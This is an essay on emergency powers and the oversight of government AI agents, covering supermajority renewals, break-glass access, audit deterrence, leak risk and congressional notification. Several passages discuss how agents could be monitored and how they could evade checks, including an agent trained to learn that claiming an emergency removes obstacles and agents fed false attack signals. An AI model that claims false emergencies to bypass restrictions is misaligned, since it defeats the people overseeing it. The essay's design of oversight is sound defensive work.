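The law professor Bruce Ackerman thinks each renewal of emergency powers should be harder to pass than the last. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he would let the executive act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70, and all later ones 80. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to share information with it and to avoid using the powers against it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

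Ackerman's rule lets a fifth of the legislature end a state of emergency while the danger is still real. He can answer that a government with a lasting problem should ask for ordinary legislation. A harder problem is that a president could let one emergency lapse and declare another on nearly the same facts. A supermajority requirement also restrains very little while people are frightened. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised military force with only one vote against it across both houses. The law professor David Cole objects that the people who suffer most in emergencies are often foreigners and minorities with few votes, and he would rely more on judges to protect them.

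Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency because it has more information and can move quickly and secretly. It will make mistakes, but they see no good evidence that it errs more often in emergencies than at other times, or that judges would do better. They also doubt that emergency powers only ever grow, since governments have given up many after wars. They think elections and public opinion restrain presidents better than statutes do.

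Stephen Holmes replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that professionals who face emergencies every day do not abandon their rules. He describes two nurses who checked a patient's blood type aloud together before an urgent transfusion, because people under pressure make mistakes that a quick check can catch. His example is good evidence for requiring a second signature from a trained colleague already in the room, but weaker evidence for asking a court or a committee, which Posner and Vermeule could fairly call a different kind of delay.

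Oren Gross accepts that a crisis may call for illegal acts, but he does not want to bend the law to cover them. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who believe it necessary should break the law openly, admit it, and ask the public to judge them. The public can ratify the act through a pardon, an acquittal, re-election or a statute that protects the officials from lawsuits, or it can punish the officials. Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority and then asked Congress to approve, which it did that August. Critics such as David Dyzenhaus fear that officials would come to expect forgiveness, and that a frightened public would grant it.

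Gross's proposal restrains only people who fear punishment, so a government that used AI agents would have to record which person ordered the illegal act, and that person would have to admit giving the order. If the agent worked in secret, as most military and intelligence systems would, the public could not judge the act.

### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

If executives need broad emergency powers to respond well, countries whose constitutions grant those powers should have fewer disaster deaths. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested this in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022). About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored them on such matters as who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it, and what the executive may then do. They compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters, controlling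 for each disaster's severity.

One study found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in disasters. The researchers had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that governments harmed basic human rights more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

The finding counts against the claim that stronger executives save lives, but it doesn't prove that they cause more deaths. A country with weak institutions or a history of coups may both write broad emergency powers and build bad flood defences, so the powers themselves may not explain the deaths. No measure of severity captures everything about an earthquake, and some governments conceal deaths. Many governments also handle floods under ordinary statutes and never use the constitution's emergency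 clauses. The score combines the speed of a declaration with the breadth of the powers that follow, so it cannot isolate the effect of making the executive wait for approval. Presidential democracies also lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, which supports Hamilton's argument.

### Six hours in South Korea

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone, but he must notify the National Assembly without delay and end martial law if a majority of all its members (151 of 300) demands it. American law forbids this kind of legislative veto. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, while he was fighting an opposition majority over budgets and impeachments. The times below are approximate.

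| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television, minutes after a brief meeting with some of his ministers |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:37 p.m. | Police close the Assembly's gates; some legislators climb the fence |
| 11:49 p.m. | The first helicopters carrying special forces land in the grounds |
| 12:33 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have piled up furniture |
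| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party |
| 1:10 a.m. | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |

Several officers slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over central Seoul, delayed the helicopters' clearance for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose commander had told him to bring legislators out of the building, told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him around 12:30 and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Hong Jang-won, a senior intelligence official, testified that he did not help when Yoon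 called to demand arrests. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators, but the Constitutional Court did not believe him and removed him from office in April 2025.

The officers deserve only part of the credit, because thousands of citizens surrounded the building, legislators broadcast their journeys live, and the soldiers were badly prepared. But the vote came just 72 minutes after the first landing, so a 40-minute delay was large relative to the time available. The colonel caused that delay by withholding a routine approval. An automated force could get the same clearance from another program in milliseconds, unless its designers had reserved the decision for a person.

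The legislature's check also worked only because it was fast. If the check had depended on a report due in 48 hours, soldiers would have emptied the Assembly before the report arrived. A two-thirds rule would have required 200 votes, but only 190 members had got in.

### Emergencies that AI could make permanent

Rozenshtein argues that the best limit on emergency powers has been that emergencies were rare and ended. AI may change this by letting foreign governments and others find weaknesses and attack cheaply at any time. He imagines an AI-assisted attack on power, water and banking. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA and other powers, and AI systems start monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance remains in place, ready for the next emergency.

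He adds that the president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. Such a system could cause trouble even if no one manipulated it. Suppose it reviews 40,000 suspicious incidents a year and wrongly classes one in a thousand as an attack that justifies emergency powers. That makes 40 false emergencies a year. If each lasted 30 days, the country would be in a state of emergency almost all the time. Officials could produce the same result on purpose by lowering the threshold for an alarm, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Posner and Vermeule might answer that a good system would make the executive's judgement more accurate. That is possible, but a legislature could rely on the system only if its own experts could see the evidence and test the threshold.

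Rozenshtein mentions, as one possible reform, ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. Bills in Congress would end most emergencies after 30 days unless both houses approved them. The president would need a majority in each house to continue an emergency, whereas today he needs a third of one house. Rozenshtein concedes that a president could veto such a law, but Congress could attach an expiry date to each new emergency permission for an AI agent, as it did with the 150-day tariffs.

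Software can make emergency powers expire more reliably than they do under the National Emergencies Act. If an AI agent needs a digital credential to search bank records, and the credential stops working on the thirtieth day, nobody has to sue or persuade the president to switch the agent off. This works only if the officials who want to continue cannot issue a new credential themselves. The law would also have to treat a second declaration on the same facts as a renewal, and require agencies to disconnect whatever they built for the emergency and delete the data.

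The first period should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that isolates infected machines could safely run for several weeks before anyone had to vote, because staff can reconnect a machine. Even two days may be too long for an agent that arrests people or commands forces inside the country. An automatic end is also risky if an attack is still under way and legislators cannot reach the chamber. The War Powers Resolution has an exception for this case, but an AI statute would need to specify who decides that Congress cannot meet. Otherwise, a president could send soldiers to keep members out and then claim the exception himself.

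## Can a break-glass exception keep both speed and restraint?

A break-glass exception lets a user bypass a normal restriction in an emergency, but the bypass triggers an alert and is recorded for later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Like an emergency declaration, the exception allows action before review, but it usually covers one person and one task for a short time. If an AI agent normally needs three approvals before it searches tax records, an official could use the exception to start the search with one approval or none, but would have to justify doing so afterwards.

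Hospitals and technology companies already rely on such exceptions. Preuveneers and Joosen (2014), in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, credit an early argument for them to a researcher named Povey, who held that no organisation can foresee every situation when it writes its access rules, so someone will eventually have a good reason to break them. Povey proposed letting users exceed their permissions if they acknowledged doing so and the system could undo the results.

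### How the mechanism works

In a typical hospital system, a doctor tries to open a patient's record and the software blocks her, perhaps because she is not treating that patient. A screen warns her that she is about to override patient security. She enters her password again and types a reason, and the record opens for a limited time. The software records everything she does there under her name and flags it as an exception. Security or compliance staff monitor each use, according to 2025 guidance from the American Medical Association. In the system that Preuveneers and Joosen describe, patients can also opt out in advance, so nobody can override the block even in an emergency.

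Google's engineers prepare for a different kind of emergency, such as a faulty update that locks staff out of the systems they need to repair. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends strict limits on the break-glass exception because it bypasses the authorisation system completely. In general, only the team responsible for keeping the service running should have it. For some networks, that team should be able to use it only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. The company should monitor every use closely, and the team should test the mechanism regularly to make sure it works when needed.

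Reviewers' ability to check a use of the exception depends largely on what it unlocks. An engineer with an open-ended session can do almost anything, and the log may show little more than that the session began. If she can use only specific commands, the log shows what she did. An exception for a government AI agent should therefore unlock a named action, such as a search of three companies' accounts, and leave the agent's other restrictions in place.

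The access should also end automatically. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records in which an emergency approval produces a signed digital token. The token specifies what the user may see and for how long, and a separate controller enforces those limits. With a similar design, neither a government agent nor the official who invoked the exception could extend the access alone.

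A reviewer has to understand the work and be willing to find fault with it. Google usually leaves break-glass reviews to the user's own team, which might go through the past week's uses at a meeting. Teammates are well placed to notice when a colleague keeps opening something he doesn't need. A central team looks for outside intruders, because an attacker may do only one or two odd things in each team's systems, which a single team might miss. Google's staff also attach a case or ticket number to sensitive actions, so software can check whether the data they opened belongs to that case.

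A user may face discipline if the reviewer finds misuse. If staff keep using the break-glass exception for the same legitimate task, Barrett and colleagues recommend building a safer ordinary way to do it.

### Emergency access in hospitals

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital where staff could grant themselves access to patient records. It found that staff did this too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that appears to be the same one. About 45 percent of users had authorised themselves and opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records in this way.

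Half of all records can be opened through the exception at least once even if only a small share of accesses use it. Suppose staff open each record ten times, with a 7 percent chance of using the exception each time. The chance that a record has at least one such access is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. In a hospital with 100,000 records, that rate would still produce about 70,000 exceptions to check.

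Most of the staff were probably trying to do their jobs. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that medical care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict access rules. If the rules leave out people who regularly need a record, those people override them every day and click through the warning out of habit. Managers then have little reason to fix the rules, because the work still gets done. Røstad proposes basing ordinary access on how care actually proceeds, which would reduce the need for overrides.

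An employer can also create the problem by restricting too many records. The American Medical Association describes health systems that put break-the-glass protection on the records of all their employees, many of whom are their patients. The extra step repeatedly delays doctors who treat these employees. The association recommends protecting only the employees who ask for it.

Australia's national health record system had far fewer emergency uses. According to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019), the national audit office counted 205 in March 2019, about 0.1 percent of all accesses. Only 8.2 percent of these emergency uses, or about 17, involved a record with access controls. In the rest, the user apparently had nothing to override. Still, 8.2 percent is far more than if staff had chosen records at random, because patients had set an access code on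 only about one record in a thousand.

Even with so few uses, oversight was weak. GovTech Review's *My Health Record expansion "largely effective"* reports that the auditors found the agency running the system lacked sufficient assurance about how people were using emergency access. OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report*, from Australia's privacy regulator, found that most of the healthcare providers surveyed knew they had to report misuse, but fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs, one of the main ways to discover it.

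### Why overuse weakens the deterrent

The threat from insiders is real. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, cite research that attributes about a quarter of breaches of protected health information to employees' unauthorised access. A simple model shows when later review would deter them. Let g be the value of misuse to the user, P the penalty, N the number of uses in a month and R the number that reviewers have time to check. If N is larger than R, and the reviewers choose at random and always recognise misuse, it does not pay when:

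g < (R/N) × P

Suppose reviewers can check 50 uses a month, the penalty is 100 units and a user would gain 10 units from misuse.

| Uses per month | Chance of review | Expected penalty | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | No |
| 400 | 12.5% | 12.5 | No |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | It breaks even |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | Yes |

Honest users weaken the deterrent as much as dishonest ones. If hundreds of nurses click through the warning out of habit, the few people who are snooping become much less likely to face a review. Once misuse becomes worth the risk, it adds to the number of overrides and further lowers the chance that any one of them is reviewed.

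At 1,000 uses, doubling the number of reviewers would raise the chance of review from 5 to 10 percent. If better ordinary rules cut the uses to 100, the chance would rise to 50 percent with the original number of reviewers. A heavier penalty would also help, but reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and a doctor who fears being punished unjustly may hesitate in a real emergency, since most of the benefit of acting would go to the patient.

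Software can help reviewers choose what to check. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system logged over 4 million accesses in one week. It describes software that looks for an ordinary reason for each access, so that people can concentrate on accesses without one. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that this software could explain over 94 percent of accesses. At that rate, up to 240,000 accesses a week would remain unexplained at Michigan. An explanation shows only that an access was plausible, since a nurse may have a reason to open a record and still read parts of it out of curiosity.

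Even imperfect software could restore much of the deterrent. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 monthly uses, and those include 80 percent of the misuse. If reviewers check 50 of the flagged uses instead of 50 picked at random from all 1,000, their chance of catching any given misuse rises from 5 to 40 percent. They should still check some unflagged uses at random, because otherwise users who learn what the software looks for could avoid review.

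### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, three senior officials review most new autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most aspects of this review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole that the 2023 revision kept from the original 2012 directive.

It is hard to tell how often officials have used the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, so no waiver was needed, or officials had waived the review for every weapon that did, making the exception the usual practice.

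Congress has since made waivers easier to count. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex.

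The waiver provision provides an alert and a stated reason, as a hospital's break-glass system does, but the alert may come a month late. It sets no maximum length for a waiver, appoints nobody to judge whether the need was urgent, and imposes no penalty if it was not. Legislators who object would have to use their ordinary powers to pass laws and control spending.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also leaves out some urgent cases because it does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI agent that attacks computer networks needs neither this review nor a waiver from it. A low number of waivers would therefore be poor evidence of how freely the military uses AI agents in cyber operations.

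Emergency surveillance orders come closer to a complete break-glass design. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general may approve surveillance before a court does, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use the results as evidence.

### When the president invokes the exception

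A doctor's employer can punish her for misusing emergency access, and she does not choose her reviewer. A president may control both the chance of review and the penalty, and if either falls to zero, there is no expected penalty to deter misuse. He can dismiss most reviewers inside the executive branch, and officials who answer to him may hold the logs. He can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for many of their official acts.

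Google's method of peer review would also be hard to copy, because a president has no peers in the executive branch. Barrett and colleagues warn that even an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager. They suggest letting approvers refer such requests to an investigations team afterwards, or having an independent auditor review a share of approvals.

Someone outside the executive branch would have to review a president's use of a break-glass exception. A court could review an emergency search of private records. For decisions about policy or strategy, Congress's audit office could examine the logs and report to a committee, which could make an abuse public or press for a new law.

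As soon as the president acts under the exception, the software should send an alert and a copy of the log to an outside body, so that a later order to delete the original would not destroy the evidence. For secret operations, this would require a secure channel and staff with security clearances at the outside body. Because the administration would still operate the computers, outsiders would also have to test whether the software sends the alerts.

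Some consequences should not depend on a prosecutor. The statute could suspend the emergency permission if reviewers have not examined a use of it by a fixed date, so an administration that obstructed the review would lose the exception. Courts could exclude evidence from an improper search. A pardon would not prevent either consequence, nor would it stop an impeachment or a prosecution under state law.

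A break-glass exception can also keep a second person involved. Barrett and colleagues note that a colleague's approval for a broad level of access can serve as a break-glass mechanism. A government could reduce three required approvals to one in an emergency, and let any of five officials give it. One of the five will usually answer within minutes, a delay that matters little in most crises. However, an official who owes his job to the president may be a weak check.

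### When an AI agent reports the emergency

Hospital staff must sign their names to the claim of an emergency. If a government AI agent makes the claim, a written reason is worth much less, because the agent can produce a plausible one for every request in seconds. The software should instead require a reference to something the agent cannot create or edit, such as a case that a human officer opened or a reading from a separate sensor.

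The agent that reports an emergency should not also gain access. Developers who train an agent to complete tasks may accidentally teach it that reporting an emergency removes obstacles. An outsider could also feed it false signs of an attack. A second system could check the evidence, but a copy of the same model might make the same mistake, so the second system should use different data and preferably a different model.

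An agent does not fear punishment, so the deterrent works only if a person is held responsible for its use of the exception. The natural choice is the official who allowed the agent to invoke it, but nobody could fairly be held responsible for claims that arrive faster than he can read them. If an agent invoked the exception 1,000 times a day, reviewers who could check 50 uses a month would see about one in 600.

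Barrett and colleagues describe a rate limiter, a separate program that restricts how often their automated tools can act by requiring a token for each change. An emergency exception could work the same way. If the limiter gave an agent one emergency token a day, reviewers who can check 50 uses a month could examine every use. A person would have to approve any further request, and a sudden run of requests would indicate either a real crisis or a fault in the agent.

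Povey's condition that the system could undo the results is also a good limit on what the agent may do with a token. Staff can reconnect a computer or release a delayed payment the next morning, but they can't recall a confidential file sent to another agency, so the agent should wait for a person before sending one.

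## Do more overseers mean more leaks?

A log that helps an overseer judge an AI agent's conduct can also help an enemy or a thief. Depending on the agent's work, it could reveal:

- targets, such as the people whose bank accounts an agent is about to freeze;
- sources, if the agent quoted an informant's report in its reasoning;
- methods, such as which foreign phone networks an agency can tap;
- personal data, including tax, medical or immigration records;
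- weaknesses, such as attacks that the agent missed or instructions that made it misbehave.

AI agents can be easier to audit than people because they leave full records, but one stolen file of those records could expose thousands of cases. Hamilton counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, and officials who want to keep outsiders away from AI logs can make the same argument. The strength of that argument depends on how many people already know the secret and how likely the overseers are to reveal it.

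### The chance of a leak

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same probability p of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. All n people stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1 percent and adds eight overseers to groups of different sizes.

| People who already know | Yearly chance of a leak | With eight overseers |
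|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 39.8% |

If 500 officials, soldiers and contractors already know a secret, telling eight overseers adds less than half a percentage point to an already large risk of a leak, but if only five people know, it more than doubles the risk. A president who has told hundreds of his own staff therefore has a weak case for excluding a few legislators solely because more people would know.

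He could reply that politicians leak more readily than officials do. If each overseer had a 5 percent chance of leaking in a year, fifty times the rate for the others, the figure for the largest group would rise from 39.4 to 59.8 percent. In the last 15 days before a raid, the eight overseers would add a risk of about 1.7 percent if they were equally likely to leak on any day of the year, but they would probably be most tempted to leak in those days. Even a 1.7 percent risk might be too much for a commander whose troops could be ambushed.

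Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. For each case, he used the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure to calculate the lowest leak rate that would have given at least an even chance of exposure by that date. The rate was about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. The 0.1 percent in the table is about four times his highest figure and 240 times his lowest.

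The estimates could be too low or too high. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, although far fewer probably did, and a smaller group would imply a higher leak rate per person. But he could study only secrets that had come out, which may make people seem more likely to leak than they are. He acknowledged both problems.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, showed that Grimes had misapplied a formula to groups whose size changes over time. Some of his curves implied that a secret could become less likely to have leaked as the years passed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula, and his results for groups of constant size still stood. It did not answer another reader's objection, in the same discussion, that no general leak rate could be derived from three cases, one of which gave a figure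 over fifty times larger than the other two.

There may be no general rate of leaking, because access alone doesn't make people leak. Some leak because they believe the secret is wrong or want to win a policy dispute, and others because they want money or are careless. A programme that shocks its own staff raises everyone's p at once, so the assumption that people leak independently fails just when a leak is most likely. Overseers could even reduce the total risk, because an employee who trusts a cleared committee to stop an abuse has less reason to call a journalist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017), the intelligence committees also have a lawful procedure for making classified information public.

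### Telling eight legislators

American law already restricts who hears about the most sensitive operations. A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions in another country while hiding the US government's part in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the president must approve each one in a document called a finding. If there is no time to write the finding beforehand, it must be written within 48 hours of his authorising the action. He must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts.

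In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. This practice is called limited notification. He must give his reasons in writing, and after 180 days he must either let every committee member see the finding or explain why he still will not.

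Congress created the arrangement in 1980, after President Carter had sent troops to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees. Most members reportedly understood his need for secrecy, but Senator Birch Bayh, who led the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in future "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* adds that legislators tightened the test in 1991. They wanted presidents to use limited notification only for covert actions that as few people as possible should know about, and to restrict knowledge just as strictly within the executive branch. The leak formula supports that condition, because excluding committee members does little to protect a secret that hundreds of officials share.

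A president may also withhold notice from the eight, but he must then inform the full committees in a "timely fashion" after the action begins, though the law sets no specific deadline.

None of the eight can veto a covert action. They can object in person, which may make a president reconsider. Over time they can also press their committees not to refill the CIA reserve fund that generally pays for new covert actions. Supporters of limited notification consider this enough influence. Critics reply that the eight cannot use it well, because they are not allowed to take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

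Senator John D. Rockefeller IV made this complaint in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's surveillance of Americans without warrants. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or counsel to consult, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it (reproduced in Media Matters, 2006). He released the letter in December 2005, after President George W. Bush had acknowledged the programme.

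Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, responded scornfully in a statement that The Washington Times (2005) printed. He said a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". He pointed out that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with the other legislators at the briefings. Roberts also recalled Rockefeller praising the programme to Cheney on many occasions.

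Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have objected, but an objection carries little weight if the senator cannot say what is wrong. The problem would be worse with AI. To judge whether an agent's searches had stayed within the law, a senator would have to understand test results, access rules and a very long log, and few could do so without a technician.

The covert-action rules would also not cover many military uses of AI. They exempt "traditional military activities", and the armed forces do not typically tell Congress about sensitive operations in advance. Using an AI agent to disrupt a foreign network might therefore require a presidential finding and advance notice to Congress if the CIA did it as a covert action, but not if a military commander did it.

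### Who has leaked

In March 2025, a leak came from the top of the executive branch. President Trump's national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Senior officials were using the chat to discuss air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the chat had 19 members and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used his personal phone to send them the number of aircraft and the strike times two to four hours before the attack.

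Some of these details matched an email that the military had classified as secret. Hegseth said he had sent only an unclassified summary, and he had the authority to declassify the details. The inspector general still concluded that he had broken the department's rules on personal devices and created risks for American forces. Poor security had let the journalist into the chat, and it also left investigators without a complete record. The chat was set to delete messages automatically, so they had to rely partly on the copy published by the journalist's magazine, The Atlantic.

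Three months later, another leak led the administration to restrict what it told Congress. The United States struck Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June, and an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. According to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025), officials posted the assessment late on a Monday on CAPNET, a system for sharing classified documents with Congress. CNN reported parts of it the next afternoon. Administration sources told Axios they would now post less there because information leaked almost as soon as it arrived.

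Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats. But Good Morning America (2025) noted that the administration had not publicly claimed that the leak came through CAPNET. Crawford and Himes (2025), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House intelligence committee, wrote to the attorney general and the FBI director that they knew of no evidence about the source. They promised to review their committee's controls and said they still expected complete and timely intelligence, as the law requires. The timing fits a leak from Congress and a leak by an official who read the assessment while it was new and disliked the president's claim that the sites had been "obliterated" equally well.

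Distrust of Congress came up again on 3 January 2026, when US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the White House briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation had begun. Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak". TheWrap's *Trump Shares Maduro Capture Photos* quotes a more practical reason from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The raid depended on conditions that the military checked every night, so he could have told legislators only that it might happen at some point in the next 15 days. That is a good reason not to update them every night, but the president could still have told the eight leaders once that he had approved a raid. They would then have had to keep the secret for the whole period.

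*Trump administration thanks news media for keeping quiet before Maduro capture* (Bauder, 2026) reports that several news organisations still learned of the raid in advance. They held the story to protect American troops, and Rubio thanked them for this. Since the administration had not told Congress, the most likely sources were in the executive branch. Prosecutors later indicted a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, accusing him of using classified information to bet on the timing of the raid. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that he made more than $400,000.

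PolitiFact judged that the failure to warn Congress went against laws and precedents. The failure also deepened an existing dispute. In early November, Rubio had told legislators in a classified briefing that the United States had no legal authority to invade Venezuela and remove Maduro, according to two people who were there. Hours later, the Senate rejected a measure to block an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Democrats now accuse Rubio of deliberately misleading them. The two people were disclosing what officials had said in a classified meeting, and they could have come from either branch.

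Criminal cases also involve both branches. Henry Kyle Frese, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, was sentenced to prison for giving classified information to journalists. James Wolfe, a former head of security for the Senate intelligence committee, was sentenced to two months for lying to the FBI about his contacts with the media. Prosecutors did not accuse him of disclosing classified information, according to Euronews (2019).

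There seems to be no public count of leaks by branch. The Justice Department counts the suspected leaks that agencies refer to it. It received 88 referrals in 2018, more than in any reported year before Trump took office, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The lowest total was 18, in 2015. The list of referrals that The Intercept (2021) obtained does not name the agency that made each one. The FBI investigates only a few referrals, and many of those investigations never identify a suspect. A Senate committee counted news stories instead and found 125 with leaks in the first four months of Trump's first term, about one a day (The Washington Times, 2017). However, a count of stories does not identify the leakers.

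Even a perfect count of leaks from each branch would not by itself show whose people are more likely to leak, because far more people handle secrets in the executive branch than in Congress. If executive officials were responsible for 95 of every 100 leaks but made up 99 percent of the people with access, a person with access in Congress would be about five times as likely to leak as an executive official. It could also be that executive officials are more likely to leak, and there is not enough public data to tell.

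### Ways to show overseers less

A government can limit the damage from leaks by controlling what overseers see, when they see it and whether they can copy it. Each of these limits also affects what overseers can do about an abuse.

| Design | What it reveals | What an overseer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | The full record, after the action | Investigate and change the rules | In use |
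| Secure reading room | Full documents, with no copies to take away | Object in time, if access comes early enough | In use for classified papers |
| Cleared technical staff | Full records, to a few more people | Test the executive's claims | Cleared staff exist; a specialist AI office is a proposal |
| Summaries | Facts that the executive selects | Ask questions, but not detect omissions | In use |
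| AI auditor | Alerts about likely violations | Demand the records behind an alert | Proposal |

Delaying disclosure works best for secrets that are sensitive only briefly. An enemy can't use the hour of a raid once the raid is over, but revealing an informant's name may be dangerous for decades. A single waiting period for a whole AI log would therefore keep some facts hidden too long and release others too soon. A statute could instead require agencies to report within 48 hours what an agent did and under which legal authority, while withholding names and technical details until later.

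A reading room is often a better compromise for secrets that stay dangerous. Congress already has secure rooms where members and cleared staff read classified papers. After the Iran leak, officials could have moved such assessments from CAPNET to one of these rooms and recorded who opened them. An AI log with a million entries is too long to read on paper, so the room would need a computer that can search it. Recording each search would help catch a leaker, but it could also reveal to the agency what congressional investigators suspect, so Congress's own security staff should keep the record.

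Giving overseers technical help adds little risk of a leak when many people already know the secret. Suppose the eight leaders shared four cleared experts who could examine an AI agent on their behalf. With 500 others informed and p still at 0.1 percent, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 39.8 to 40.1 percent. That increase is worth accepting to have overseers who understand what they are reading. O'Keefe's proposed AI office for Congress would supply such experts, and Forethought wants Congress's audit office to be able to examine AI in national security agencies.

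Reviewing summaries takes less work and risks fewer leaks than reviewing the original entries, but the agency under review usually writes the summaries. Overseers could check them by comparing a random sample with the originals. If 2 percent of 10,000 summaries were misleading, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 87 percent of the time, while exposing only 1 percent of the log. This works only if the overseers choose the sample themselves and the agency cannot leave entries out of the log.

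An AI auditor could in theory read everything and pass on very little. The Lawfare scholars say it is an open question whether anyone can design a system that audits executive AI without revealing sensitive information. Forethought notes that people are already trying to build audit tools for companies that use large amounts of AI labour, and would like those tools adapted for classified work.

In one possible design, the auditor would run inside the agency's secure network and check each logged action against a fixed list of rules. If an agent seemed to have searched a citizen's messages without a warrant, the auditor would send a court or committee only the rule number, the date and a reference to the record. Someone with a security clearance would then read that record in a secure room.

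The protection this offers would depend on the false alarm rate. Suppose an agency's AI agents take a million actions a year and 100 of those actions break a rule. An auditor that catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags one lawful action in a thousand would send about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 would be real. Overseers would have to open about 11 records of lawful actions for each violation they found, but they would never need to see about 99.9 percent of the log.

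Alerts can give away secrets too. Anyone who reads a warning that an agent may have monitored journalists learns that such monitoring may exist. If overseers could ask the auditor anything they liked, they could learn where an operation was by asking about one country at a time. The law would have to fix the list of rules in advance and restrict the auditor to reporting breaches of them. A spy could also steal every agency's logs from one place if a single auditor had access to them all, so each agency should have its own auditor.

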